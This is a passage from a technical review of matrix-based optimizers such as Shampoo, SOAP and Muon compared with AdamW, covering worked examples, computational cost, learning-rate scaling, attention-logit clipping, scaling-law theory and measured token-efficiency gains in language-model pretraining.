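Later versions use running averages instead of sums. An off-diagonal entry of L is large when two rows of the gradient tend to change together. After one step of the example, L is [[50.005, 49.995], [49.995, 50.005]]. Its entries are nearly equal because the gradient's two rows are almost identical. The inverse fourth root of L multiplies the strong direction by 0.316 and the weak one by 3.16. The inverse fourth root of R applies the same scaling from the other side, so the strong direction goes from 10 to 1 and the weak one from 0.1 to 1. The resulting update is the identity matrix, [[1, 0], [0, 1]],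 which moves the weights equally far in both directions.

L and R approximate a full table of how every weight's gradient relates to every other's. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, the full table would have about 280 trillion entries, while L and R have 34 million between them. Computing the inverse roots is still slow, so practical versions recompute them only every several steps and use slightly outdated roots in between. Magakyan and colleagues also note that Shampoo needs workarounds to match Adam in practice. One is grafting, in which Shampoo sets the direction of the update and another optimizer, usually Adam, sets its size.

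SOAP, which Vyas and colleagues published in 2024, runs Adam in Shampoo's coordinates. It computes the eigenvectors Q_L and Q_R of L and R, which are the axes along which the gradient statistics are uncorrelated. Each step then has three parts:

- Rotate the gradient: G′ = Q_LᵀGQ_R.
- Apply Adam to G′, which gives an update N′.
- Rotate the update back: N = Q_L N′ Q_Rᵀ.

In the example, the rotated gradient is [[10, 0], [0, 0.1]]. The two directions are separate entries, so Adam scales both to 1, and rotating back gives the identity matrix again. SOAP updates Adam's averages at every step, so using eigenvectors that are several steps old does little harm.

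### Muon

Muon, short for "momentum orthogonalized by Newton–Schulz", works directly on the momentum matrix M instead of using the gradient statistics. If M has the singular value decomposition UΣVᵀ, the ideal Muon update is O = UVᵀ, which keeps M's singular vectors and sets every singular value to 1. UVᵀ is the semi-orthogonal matrix nearest to M. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* also derives UVᵀ as the update that lowers the loss most, to a first-order approximation, among all updates whose singular values are at most 1.

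In the example, UVᵀ is the identity. The strong direction accounts for 10 parts of the immediate fall in the loss and the weak direction for 0.1, so the extra movement along the weak direction helps only over many steps.

Computing an exact singular value decomposition at every step would be slow. Muon first divides the momentum by its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, so that no singular value exceeds 1. It then repeats this Newton–Schulz iteration, usually five times:

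X ← aX + b(XXᵀ)X + c(XXᵀ)²X

The iteration leaves U and V unchanged and replaces each singular value σ with aσ + bσ³ + cσ⁵. It needs only matrix multiplications, which GPUs do quickly. Jordan and colleagues' original code uses a = 3.4445, b = −4.7750 and c = 2.0315. With these values, the example goes as follows:

| Iteration | Strong direction | Weak direction |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 | 0.01 |
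| 1 | 0.70 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 1.11 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.72 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The result is 0.70 times the identity. With these coefficients, small values rise quickly and most of the others stay between about 0.7 and 1.3, but they don't settle at 1. The coefficients 2, −1.5 and 0.5 make the values settle at 1, but only double a small value with each iteration, so the weak direction would reach just 0.31 after five. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that the model uses eight iterations with the first set of coefficients, then two with the second. In the example, this brings both directions to 1.00.

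A singular value of zero stays zero no matter how many iterations the optimizer runs, and very small ones remain small. Magakyan and colleagues tested how much this matters by keeping only the strongest directions in each update, in models of 77 to 354 million parameters. Keeping the top half made little difference. Keeping the top quarter made training about 10 to 20 percent less token-efficient, and keeping the top tenth made it about 50 percent less so.

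The singular values that enter the iteration also shrink as models grow. In layers up to mid-late depth, they fell roughly as model size to the power −0.25, so a model 100 times larger would have values about a third as large. In some late layers, the exponent was as steep as −0.96, which would make them about 1/80 as large. Five iterations may therefore be enough for most of a large model but not for its last layers. This conclusion extrapolates from models of at most 2.8 billion parameters.

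A full Muon step, with weight decay and the Nesterov form of momentum (which counts the newest gradient once more), is:

M_t = μM_{t−1} + G_t

O_t = NewtonSchulz(G_t + μM_t)

W_t = (1 − ηλ)W_{t−1} − ηsO_t

The factor s adjusts for the shape of the matrix. Developers normally apply Muon only to the matrices inside the network and keep AdamW for single-column parameters, the embeddings and the output layer. Each row of the embedding matrix belongs to one token, so its rows are less related to one another than those of an ordinary weight matrix. Scion, a related optimizer (Pethick et al., 2025), covers the whole network. It measures update size differently for each type of layer and uses Muon-like updates for the inner matrices.

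On the 2×2 gradient, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | Update | Strong direction | Weak direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | [[5.05, 4.95], [4.95, 5.05]] | 10 | 0.1 |
| Sign update (Adam's first step) | [[1, 1], [1, 1]] | 2 | 0 |
| Shampoo, SOAP and exact Muon | [[1, 0], [0, 1]] | 1 | 1 |
| Muon, five fast iterations | [[0.70, 0], [0, 0.70]] | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Shampoo, SOAP and Muon produce the same update here because the statistics come from a single gradient. Over a long run, their updates differ. If the gradient along a direction is mostly noise, its sign keeps changing, and SOAP takes small steps along that direction, as Adam would. Muon keeps no record of past variation, so it raises the singular value of whatever remains in the momentum toward 1.

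### Memory, computation and tuning

The table gives the resource use for a square weight matrix. Memory is the number of values the optimizer stores per weight, in addition to the weight and its gradient.

| Optimizer | Memory | Extra matrix work | Main settings to tune |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent with momentum | 1 | None | Learning rate, momentum, weight decay |
| AdamW | 2 | None | Learning rate, weight decay, β₁ and β₂ |
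| Shampoo | About 5, or 6 with grafting | 4 multiplications per step, plus occasional inverse roots | AdamW's settings, how often to recompute the roots, grafting |
| SOAP | 6 | At least 6 multiplications per step, plus occasional eigenvectors | AdamW's settings, how often to recompute the eigenvectors |
| Muon | 1 | 15 multiplications per step | Learning rate, weight decay |

Muon's short list of settings comes from researchers at Essential AI, who left the Newton–Schulz coefficients at their defaults. A developer must still choose settings for AdamW, which updates part of the model.

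Muon's extra computation depends on the batch size. For a matrix with m rows and n columns, where m is the smaller number, one Newton–Schulz iteration takes at most 6m²n operations. At six operations per weight per token, ordinary training takes 6mnB for a batch of B tokens. With T iterations, the extra work is therefore at most this share of the total:

6Tm²n/(6mnB) = Tm/B

The share is 0.5 percent for m = 4,096, five iterations and a batch of 4 million tokens. With a batch of 4,096 tokens, as in the small experiments of Akhtar and colleagues, the share could exceed 60 percent even for a matrix with 512 rows.

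In a mixture of experts, the overhead is higher because each expert processes only part of the batch. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 400 billion parameters that uses 4 of its 256 routed experts for each token. Its largest batches had 134 million tokens, so an average expert received about 2.1 million. With expert matrices of 3,072 by 3,072, five iterations would add an overhead of about 0.7 percent.

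Operation counts leave out communication between GPUs. AdamW works entry by entry, so each GPU can update its own slice of a matrix. Newton–Schulz needs the whole matrix, which a large training run may have spread over many GPUs. Sirovatka and colleagues reduced this communication for the experts by processing them in batches on the GPUs that already held them. Other researchers use low-rank approximations, or orthogonalize each slice separately and synchronize the slices only occasionally.

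### Learning rates for larger models

Tuning a large model by trial and error takes too much compute to be practical. The largest model in Essential AI's tuning experiments had 3.7 billion parameters and took 100 hours to train on 128 TPU chips. Testing every combination of eight learning rates and eight weight decay values would have taken nearly 820,000 chip-hours. Developers instead tune a small model and transfer the settings to a larger one.

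The best learning rate usually changes with the model's width. Each output of a layer sums contributions from n inputs, so if every weight changes by η and the effects reinforce one another, the output changes by about nη. Under AdamW, a model four times as wide so needs about a quarter of the learning rate. This is one of the rules of the maximal update parameterization, or muP, which also sets the size of the initial weights. The rules are exact only for infinitely wide networks, and the error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n. Essential AI's researchers found that muP also works with Muon. To correct the remaining error, they searched again at each larger width over a narrower range of settings.

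Muon's updates scale differently with width. A square orthogonal matrix O preserves the length of any vector, so the update ηO, where η is the learning rate, changes the outputs by about η at any width. For other shapes, the change depends on the ratio of the number of outputs to the number of inputs. Sirovatka and colleagues multiplied the learning rate by √max(1, outputs/inputs) and found that the best learning rate then transferred across widths. *EMA-Nesterov* (2026) reproduces open-source Muon code that uses the same factor. With this rule, Muon and AdamW need separate learning rates, which for Trinity Large peaked at 0.0008 for Muon and 0.0002 for AdamW.

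Another rule scales Muon's updates to the same size as AdamW's, so that one learning rate works for both. If n is now the matrix's larger dimension, the entries of UVᵀ have a typical size (root mean square) of 1/√n. By the same measure, the entries of AdamW's updates are typically about 0.2, so the rule multiplies UVᵀ by 0.2√n. Kimi K2 used this factor, and DeepSeek V4 used a similar one. Existing AdamW settings carry over, but the change in a layer's outputs grows as √n, so wider models need lower learning rates.

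It is unsettled which scaling factor is best. Hägele, Hernández-Cano and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction of Weight Vectors*, found that a factor based on the ratio of outputs to inputs worked noticeably better than one that matches AdamW's update size. However, they compared the two on small models, and Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V4 were trained successfully at more than a trillion parameters with the factor that matches AdamW.

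Hägele and colleagues also explain why the learning rate and weight decay have to be tuned together. Because of normalization layers, often only the direction of a weight matrix matters, not its overall size. Adam and Muon take steps of nearly fixed length, usually at right angles to the weights. A step of length 1 turns a weight vector of length 10 by 5.7 degrees, but one of length 5 by 11.3 degrees. The step also makes the vector longer, increasing a length of 10 to √101, or about 10.05. As the weights grow, the same learning rate turns them less and less.

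Weight decay shrinks the weights, counteracting the growth caused by updates. If every step is at right angles to the weights, the two effects balance when each step is about √(2ηλ) of the weights' length, where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay. With η = 0.001 and λ = 0.1, that is 1.4 percent per step. Halving the learning rate and doubling the weight decay would leave this percentage unchanged. Hägele and colleagues propose fixing the length of the weights and learning their scale separately, which removes the need for weight decay. With this change, the best learning rate in their tests stayed the same across model widths for both Adam and Muon.

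### Attention logits and MuonClip

Moonshot's researchers ran into a more serious problem with growing weights when they scaled up Muon. In each attention head, the model computes a query vector q and a key vector k, both of length d, for every token. The attention logit, q·k/√d, determines how much one token draws on another. When logits become extremely large, a head puts nearly all its attention on one token and training can become unstable.

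According to *Kimi K2*, the largest logits quickly passed 1,000 in a trial run of a model with 53 billion parameters, 9 billion of them active for each token. Logits that large usually led to loss spikes and sometimes to failed runs. The problem was less common with AdamW.

Moonshot's solution, QK-Clip, shrinks a head's query and key weights after an update if that head's logits are too large. During the forward pass, the training program records each head's largest logit in the batch, S_max. If S_max exceeds a threshold τ, the program calculates γ = τ/S_max and multiplies both sets of weights by √γ. With τ = 100 and a largest logit of 400, γ is 0.25, so both sets of weights are halved and that logit falls to 100. In Kimi K2, all heads share one part of the key, so QK-Clip leaves the weights for that part unchanged and multiplies the matching query weights by γ instead.

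MuonClip combines Muon with weight decay, update sizes matched to AdamW's, and QK-Clip. Moonshot used it to train Kimi K2 without a loss spike. QK-Clip acted at least once on 12.7 percent of the attention heads during the first 70,000 steps. After that, every head's logits stayed below the threshold of 100, so QK-Clip had no further effect. Moonshot also tested a much stricter threshold of 30 on a 3-billion-parameter model, and clipping made almost no difference to the loss.

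Moonshot hypothesizes that the logits grow large because Muon's updates are more likely than AdamW's to line up with directions that are already large in the weights, enlarging them further. AdamW's updates usually have a few dominant directions, while Muon's are equally strong in all directions. A logit depends on the product of the query and key weights, which compounds the growth. Moonshot's researchers found that an earlier 16-billion-parameter model had more evenly spread singular values when they trained it with Muon instead of Adam. This fits the hypothesis but doesn't show that alignment causes the growth.

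Other developers prevent the problem by normalizing queries and keys before comparing them, which limits the logits directly. Sirovatka and colleagues chose this method for Trinity partly because they were using Muon. Moonshot couldn't use it because Kimi K2's attention design never computes the full keys during inference. DeepSeek V4's design allows normalization, so its developers didn't need QK-Clip.

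### Adoption in released models

Muon has become common in large open models within two years. *On MUON optimization* (2026) reports that the highest-ranked language models with a publicly known optimizer all used either AdamW or, far more often, Muon or one of its variants. Kimi K2, GLM-5 and DeepSeek V4 all used Muon, as did Trinity Large, which trained on 17 trillion tokens without a loss spike. These runs show that Muon can be stable at large scale, but they don't show how many more tokens AdamW would have needed.

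DeepSeek V4 still uses AdamW for its embeddings, output layer, normalization weights and a few other small parameters. The newer model described in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) has 196 billion parameters in lookup tables, and AdamW would have to store two values for each of them. DeepSeek's researchers replaced AdamW with Sinkhorn balancing for these tables, the token embeddings and the output layer. Sinkhorn balancing stores only momentum, and it alternately rescales the rows and columns of the update until all rows have about the same size and so do all columns. They report that it also outperformed Adam. It isn't a substitute for Muon's orthogonalization, because the rows and columns of the 2×2 example are already balanced and it would leave the strong direction 100 times stronger than the weak one.

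Several developers now apply Muon to each attention head separately. A query matrix contains the weights of many heads side by side, and ordinary Muon orthogonalizes them all together. Kimi (2026), which announced the 2.8-trillion-parameter model Kimi K3, describes "Per-Head Muon" as a way to make learning more adaptive at scale. GLM-5 uses a similar method called Muon Split, and DeepSeek found that a head-by-head version outperformed ordinary Muon in V4.1-Flash.

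A small experiment in *When and Why Grouping Attention Heads Accelerates Muon Optimization* (2026) gave a different result. On GPT-2 Small, a model with about 124 million parameters, the head-by-head version of Muon lowered the loss faster at first, but ordinary Muon later overtook it. The paper proposes orthogonalizing heads in groups and tuning the group size.

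## Why a better update can need fewer tokens

Muon, SOAP and Shampoo enlarge the weak directions of an update relative to the strong ones, which could save tokens in two ways. First, gradient descent takes far more steps to learn weak directions than strong ones, so learning the weak ones faster shortens training. Second, an optimizer that learns weak directions slowly gains little from the more accurate gradients of a large batch, so it wastes more of the text in each batch.

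### Rare patterns and weak directions

The simplest setting that shows uneven learning is a quadratic loss, a bowl that is steep in some directions and shallow in others. Let e_i be the distance from the best weights along direction i, and λ_i the curvature in that direction:

L = E + ½ Σ λ_i e_i²

The gradient along direction i is λ_i e_i. Gradient descent with learning rate γ subtracts γλ_i e_i from the error, which leaves (1 − γλ_i)e_i. After k steps, the error is:

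e_i(k) = (1 − γλ_i)^k e_i(0)

The direction with the highest curvature limits the learning rate γ, because the error along a direction with curvature λ_i grows if γλ_i exceeds 2. Suppose γ = 1 and three directions have curvatures of 1, 0.01 and 0.0001. The error along the first direction disappears in one step, the error along the second halves every 69 steps, and the error along the third halves every 6,931 steps.

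In text, shallow directions often correspond to rare patterns. In a simple model with a separate set of weights for each preceding word, a word's weights receive a gradient only when that word occurs, so their average curvature is proportional to the word's frequency. By Zipf's law, the 1,000th most common word is roughly a thousandth as frequent as the most common one, so its weights need about 1,000 times as many steps. Real language models share weights between words, so their directions mix many patterns.

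### From many directions to a power law

The error in each direction shrinks exponentially, but the total loss can follow a power law. Suppose that γλ_i = i^(−p) and that the squared errors start at e_i² = i^(−q), with p + q > 1. After k steps, gradient descent has nearly finished the directions where k·i^(−p) is well above 1 and has barely moved along those where it is well below 1. The border lies near i* = k^(1/p). Most of the remaining loss comes from directions beyond it:

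Σ_{i>i*} i^(−(p+q)) ∝ (i*)^(−(p+q−1)) = k^(−(p+q−1)/p)

With p = 2 and q = 0, gradient descent learns roughly 10 directions in 100 steps and 100 directions in 10,000 steps. The remaining loss falls as 1/√k.

Volkova and colleagues prove a version of this result for a model that can use only the first d directions. The other directions leave a loss that training cannot remove, which corresponds to the size term A/N^α in the Chinchilla formula. The rest of the loss falls with k and corresponds to the data term B/D^β. After about d^p steps, training makes progress in even the weakest usable direction, and this part of the loss then falls exponentially. For d = 1,000 and p = 2, that takes about a million steps.

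The proof assumes exact gradients and counts steps rather than tokens, so it applies to tokens only if the batch size is fixed and the gradient noise is small. It also assumes a quadratic loss, which language models don't have, although Volkova and colleagues cite studies that found mostly positive curvature after the early part of training.

### What equal rates would change

A preconditioner that makes each direction's rate proportional to √λ_i instead of λ_i halves the exponent p in the learning rates. The border moves out to k^(2/p), and the exponent of the remaining loss doubles. In the example with p = 2 and q = 0, the loss then falls as 1/k, so 100 steps reduce it about as much as 10,000 did before. The direction with curvature 0.0001 halves its error every 69 steps instead of every 6,931. If the preconditioner makes all the rates equal, every error shrinks as (1 − η)^k for some common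 rate η, and soon only the size term remains.

In this theory, a better optimizer has a higher exponent, and its data multiplier grows with the length of the run. Volkova and colleagues instead fitted language models with a law that has one exponent for all optimizers and a constant factor ρ_D for each. To reconcile the two laws, they assume that a nonlinear transformation converts the theoretical loss into the measured one. This transformation needs a different power for each optimizer, so it makes the laws compatible but isn't evidence for either.

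### Random-feature experiments

*On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (Ramani and Jain, 2026) measured the effect of equalizing rates in a much simpler network. It has N units with fixed random weights, and training adjusts only how the network combines their outputs. The network learns to imitate a fixed network with 100 units. The inputs have 1,000 components, and the variance of the i-th is proportional to i^(−(1+s)), so a larger s means a steeper spectrum. Ramani and Jain consider s between 0.8 and 1.2 typical of natural language.

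Ramani and Jain used eight network sizes from 25 to 5,000 units, with ten random seeds for each combination of size, spectrum and update rule. The full natural gradient, which multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the features' covariance matrix, solves the problem in one step. The other rules ran for 2,000 steps. They then fitted loss ∝ N^(−α) to the five largest sizes. A larger α means the loss falls faster as the network grows.

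| Update rule | s = 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 0.296 | 0.257 | 0.185 | 0.118 | 0.043 | 0.014 |
| Diagonal (proxy for AdamW) | 0.302 | 0.275 | 0.219 | 0.163 | 0.089 | 0.052 |
| Full natural gradient (proxy for Shampoo) | 0.351 | 0.363 | 0.343 | 0.314 | 0.257 | 0.205 |
| Sign descent | 0.228 | 0.181 | 0.141 | 0.079 | 0.041 | −0.007 |
| Matrix sign (proxy for Muon) | 0.351 | 0.362 | 0.339 | 0.308 | 0.254 | 0.221 |

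At s = 1, doubling the number of units lowers the loss by about 20 percent with the full natural gradient and 8 percent with gradient descent. Developers of language models usually compare new optimizers with AdamW, so the gap between the proxies for Muon (0.308) and AdamW (0.163) is more relevant.

Some of these exponents are unreliable. Ramani and Jain write that a power law explains more than 95 percent of the variation for every rule except sign descent, but an appendix lists 81 percent for gradient descent at s = 1 and 25 percent at s = 2. It lists 18 percent for sign descent at s = 1.

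The gap in exponents also depends on the number of steps. At s = 1 and 5,000 units, gradient descent ended with a loss 86 percent above the lowest possible with that many units. It would eventually reach the same solution as the natural gradient, so the gap should close with enough training. The experiment therefore shows the effect of uneven learning when the number of steps is fixed. A larger network can represent weaker directions, but gradient descent doesn't learn them before training ends.

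Unlike this network, language models have many layers and attention, and they learn their own features, which might even out the spectrum without help from the optimizer. The proxy for Muon also leaves out momentum. Most importantly, α describes scaling with model size, so it doesn't directly measure how many tokens an optimizer saves. Ramani and Jain cite measurements in which Muon's advantage shrinks as language models grow, which a lasting increase in the exponent would not produce.

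### Noise and the critical batch size

The variance of the noise in a batch's gradient is roughly proportional to 1/B, where B is the number of tokens in the batch. Once the gradient is accurate, adding more tokens to the batch improves it only a little.

Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, describe this cost with a relation from a 2018 paper by McCandlish and colleagues:

D = D_min(1 + B/B_crit)

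D_min is the smallest number of tokens that can reach a given loss, and B_crit is the critical batch size. The number of steps is the number of tokens used divided by the batch size B, and reaching that loss takes at least S_min = D_min/B_crit steps. At B = B_crit, the run needs 2D_min tokens and 2S_min steps.

S_min is the number of steps needed with an almost exact gradient, so it depends on how quickly the optimizer learns weak directions. If a preconditioner halves S_min and leaves D_min unchanged, B_crit doubles. The table works through a hypothetical case with D_min = 100 billion tokens:

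| Batch size | Tokens if B_crit is 4 million | Steps if B_crit is 4 million | Tokens if B_crit is 8 million | Data multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 125 billion | 125,000 | 112.5 billion | 1.11 |
| 4 million | 200 billion | 50,000 | 150 billion | 1.33 |
| 16 million | 500 billion | 31,250 | 300 billion | 1.67 |
| 64 million | 1,700 billion | 26,600 | 900 billion | 1.89 |

In the first case, increasing the batch size from 16 million to 64 million tokens uses 1.2 trillion more tokens and reduces the number of steps by only 15 percent. The same change of optimizer reduces the number of tokens needed by 10 percent at a batch size of 1 million tokens and by 47 percent at 64 million.

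Bergsma and colleagues found that the relation fits AdamW runs on language models fairly well, except at very small batch sizes. According to the formula, the smallest batch should always be the most token-efficient. But when they trained a 610-million-parameter model on about 12 billion tokens and tuned the weight decay for each batch size, the loss was lowest at 252 sequences per batch:

| Sequences per batch | 63 | 252 | 1,008 | 4,032 | 8,064 |
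|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 2.579 | 2.563 | 2.592 | 2.733 | 2.891 |

*How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (Schaipp, 2026) avoids this problem by splitting the data term of the Chinchilla formula into separate terms for batch size and number of steps. Small batches then have a disadvantage too, and the best batch size grows as D^0.57, reaching about 1.1 million for 100 billion tokens. However, the fit put the loss of a perfect predictor at nearly zero, which is impossible for natural language, so its estimate of the effect of model size is doubtful.

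Longer runs can use larger batches. Bergsma and colleagues found that B_crit grows roughly as the square root of the number of training tokens, D, and hardly depends on model size. They cite a similar fit by Zhang and colleagues, 22.91·D^0.47, from a model with 302 million parameters. It gives a critical batch size of about 1.1 million tokens for a 10-billion-token run and 10 million for a 1-trillion-token run. Zhang and colleagues define the critical batch size as the batch size at which a run needs 20 percent more tokens than the minimum, so B_crit in the formula above would be about five times as large.

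An experiment in *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) is consistent with these figures. With 10.4 billion training tokens and a tuned learning rate, the best loss varied by at most 0.001 nats across batch sizes from 256,000 to 1 million tokens, and by at most 0.004 nats when batches of 2 million were included.

### Why large clusters need large batches

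Training steps have to run one after another, because each gradient depends on the weights from the previous step. Adding GPUs therefore speeds up training mainly by dividing each batch among more of them. If each GPU gets too few tokens, it spends much of its time moving weights through memory or waiting for the other GPUs, so a developer with more GPUs has to enlarge the batch to keep them busy.

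For example, suppose 10,000 GPUs work in groups of eight, with one copy of the model per group. If each group processes one sequence of 8,192 tokens per step, the batch already has about 10 million tokens. With four sequences per group, it has about 41 million.

Developers can reduce the waste by starting with smaller batches. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) found that the critical batch size rises during training, so a batch that would be wasteful at the start may be efficient later. In NVIDIA's *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026), Khona, Vavre and colleagues started some runs at 2 million tokens per batch and repeatedly doubled the batch size until it reached the target, which was as high as 75 million.

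### Muon's advantage across batch sizes

Essential AI's *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* covers models from 100 million to 4 billion parameters and batches of up to 16 million tokens. Muon needed 10 to 15 percent fewer tokens to reach the same loss, a data multiplier of 1.11 to 1.18. For the 1-billion-parameter model, the multiplier generally rose with batch size at easier loss targets and stayed level or rose at harder ones.

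The formula predicts a rising multiplier if Muon has a higher B_crit. A constant multiplier suggests that Muon has a lower D_min and about the same B_crit. In one comparison, both optimizers were most token-efficient with batches of 3.5 million tokens, but Muon's token use grew more slowly as batches got larger than that.

To reach a loss of 3.2 nats, models with 1, 2 and 4 billion parameters all needed about 2 billion more tokens with AdamW than with Muon. Larger models reach that loss with fewer tokens, so the same difference is a larger proportion of their total. But 3.2 nats was an easy target, and the 4-billion-parameter model trained on only 50 billion tokens, while the rule of 20 tokens per parameter calls for about 80 billion, so these results are weak evidence about very long runs.

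The trend was the opposite in a smaller experiment in *Convergence Bound and Critical Batch Size of Muon Optimizer* (2025). A 320-million-parameter model generally needed fewer training examples with Muon than with AdamW, but the gap narrowed at the largest batch sizes. Muon's advantage at large batch sizes may therefore depend on the settings or the loss target.

Khona and colleagues tested much larger batches on a mixture-of-experts model with 72 billion parameters, 8 billion of them active for each token, trained on 1 trillion tokens. Muon with batches of 50 million tokens reached a lower loss than AdamW with batches of 25 million. However, only the Muon run started with smaller batches and increased their size during training, which may account for part of the difference. Each token went to only 6 of 512 experts, so each expert received an average of about 590,000 tokens from a batch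 of 50 million.

Standard SOAP recomputes its eigenvectors only every ten steps or so, without using the current gradient. With batches of 12.5 million tokens, this caused loss spikes in a 621-million-parameter model, and training diverged in an 8-billion-parameter model. Khona and colleagues fixed the problem by recomputing the eigenvectors at every step with the current gradient included. SOAP then reached about the same loss as Muon, and a further modification gave it a slight lead.

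### When Muon beats sign-based updates

*Phases of MUON* (Paquette, Marshall and colleagues, 2026) combines uneven learning and gradient noise in one mathematical model. The task is to recover an N × N matrix from noisy batch gradients that have the same row-and-column structure as those of a real network layer. The paper compares Muon with sign descent, which is Adam without its running averages.

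Momentum averages gradients over several steps, so it acts like a larger batch. With momentum coefficient μ, the effective batch size is:

B_eff = B(1 + μ)/(1 − μ)

With μ = 0.95, B_eff is 39 times the actual batch. If B_eff is well below N, only the strongest directions stand out from the noise, and Muon learns the others about as slowly as gradient descent does. If B_eff is well above N, Muon learns each direction at a rate roughly proportional to the square root of its curvature, which is what doubled the exponent in the quadratic example. Muon can do this in any coordinates, whereas sign descent needs the directions to line up with individual weights.

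For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and μ = 0.95, the transition is near 105 examples per batch. Language-model batches contain millions of tokens, so they are probably far above it, even though the theory assumes independent examples and neighboring tokens are not independent.

If all directions are equally strong, equalizing them helps little. In this case, when both methods have tuned learning rates, Muon is between half and about one and a half times as fast as sign descent. For small effective batches, the usual five Newton–Schulz iterations work better than exact orthogonalization because they amplify the weakest, noisiest directions less.

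For uneven spectra, Paquette and colleagues let the curvatures fall as i^(−p) and the squared starting errors as i^(−q), as in the derivation above. They set each optimizer's learning rate so that both would settle at the same loss, and compared how many steps they need to get close to it:

| Curvature | Starting errors | Faster optimizer |
|---|---|---|
| p > 2 | q < p + 1 | Muon |
| p > 2 | q > p + 1 | About equal |
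| 1 < p < 2 | q < 2p − 1 | Sign descent for a high target loss, Muon for a low one |
| 1 < p < 2 | q > 2p − 1 | Sign descent |
| p < 1 | q > 1 | Sign descent |
| p < 1 | q < 1 | Sign descent for a high target loss, about equal for a low one |

The theory predicts that sign descent needs only 42 percent as many steps as Muon when N = 1,024, p = 1.5 and q = 3.

It is unclear where language belongs in this table. Word frequencies alone suggest that p is near 1, while Ramani and Jain's range for natural language would put p between 1.8 and 2.2. The first estimate is on the border of the region where sign descent does well, and the second range includes the threshold beyond which Muon can win at any target loss.

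### Tests on language models

Researchers have tested parts of these explanations on real language models. Magakyan and colleagues ran the experiments most relevant to uneven learning, in which they removed weak directions from Muon's updates. Removing the weakest three-quarters of the directions reduced their small models' token efficiency, but removing only the weakest half hardly reduced it. Moderately weak directions therefore contribute to token efficiency, while the weakest seem to carry little useful signal.

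*Convergence Bound and Critical Batch Size of Muon Optimizer* also reports that the critical batch size fell as momentum rose in its 320-million-parameter experiment, as one would expect if momentum partly replaces a larger batch.

Paquette and colleagues' theory also predicts that, with large batches, Muon's best learning rate is larger than sign descent's by a factor proportional to √N. This agrees with Moonshot's 0.2√n rule, but the rule came first, so the agreement is weaker evidence for the theory than a successful prediction would be.

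Paquette and colleagues compared their equations with simulations of the same regression problem, and the two matched closely. They did not test which optimizer works better for which spectrum on language models.

Ramani and Jain propose, but have not run, an experiment that would test the spectral explanation directly. They would train models of 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters with AdamW and Muon, on ordinary web text and on a version with a flatter spectrum. If uneven learning explains Muon's advantage, the advantage should shrink on the flatter version. They estimate that the 16 training runs would take 4×10^19 FLOP, but at 20 tokens per parameter, the 6ND rule (6 FLOP per parameter per token) gives about 1.2×10^21, nearly 30 times as much. That is still only about 1/500 of the computation used to train Chinchilla.

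## How large the measured optimizer gains are, and whether they survive scaling

AdamW needs 1.1 to 2 times as many tokens, or as much computation, as Muon to reach the same loss, depending on the study. Most of these estimates come from models with fewer than 2 billion parameters, which are small enough for researchers to tune both optimizers. Whether the gain persists in larger models is harder to establish because a full search for the best settings would cost too much.

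### The main measurements

Liu and colleagues (2025) at Moonshot AI compared Muon with AdamW on models with 400 million to 1.5 billion parameters. According to Ramani and Jain, Muon matched AdamW with 52 percent of the computation, a widely cited figure. *MuonAll* (2025) describes how Liu and colleagues had added AdamW's weight decay to Muon and adjusted the size of its updates. They then trained Moonlight, a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion parameters (3 billion active), on 5.7 trillion tokens.

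In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) found much smaller gains. They compared AdamW with ten other optimizers on models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters, using 20 to 160 tokens per parameter. For each optimizer, they changed one setting at a time, kept any change that lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and repeated the search until no change did. They then fitted a curve to AdamW's losses at each model size and calculated how many tokens AdamW would need to match each competitor. In models of up to 520 million parameters, AdamW never needed more than 1.4 times as many tokens as a competitor. At 1.2 billion, it needed only about 1.1 times as many to match Muon or SOAP.

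In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that Muon, SOAP and Shampoo each trained about 1.4 times as efficiently as AdamW. The gain did not shrink as models grew from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

Volkova and colleagues' 250 runs gave larger multipliers, which differed between two model families. The table lists each optimizer's data factor ρ_D and size factor ρ_N relative to AdamW. The last two columns come from a separate fit for the OLMo models, using running time instead of tokens.

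| Optimizer | ρ_D, OLMo | ρ_D, Llama | ρ_N, OLMo | ρ_N, Llama | Time factor, OLMo | ρ_N in the time fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | 2.08 ± 0.08 | 1.41 ± 0.08 | 0.96 | 1.02 | 1.01 | 1.22 |
| Scion | 1.99 ± 0.13 | 1.73 ± 0.09 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.26 | 1.04 |
| Shampoo | 1.55 ± 0.48 | 1.16 ± 0.13 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.11 | 0.97 |
| SOAP | 2.57 ± 0.25 | 1.75 ± 0.13 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 1.44 | 0.92 |

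In the token fits, ρ_N stays near 1, so these optimizers act mainly on the data term. Qiu and colleagues' runs also suggest this, because the best model size for a given compute budget was larger with matrix-based optimizers than with Adam. An optimizer that needs less text leaves more of that budget for parameters.

Hägele and colleagues compared optimizers on mixture-of-experts models with 270 to 810 million active parameters and 1.2 to 6.7 billion total parameters. To reach a loss of 2.635, AdamW needed 1.55 times as much compute as Muon (confidence interval 1.49 to 1.63) and 2.01 times as much as MuonMD, their variant of Muon that learns the length and direction of the weights separately.

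| Study | Model size | Tokens per parameter | Muon's gain over AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
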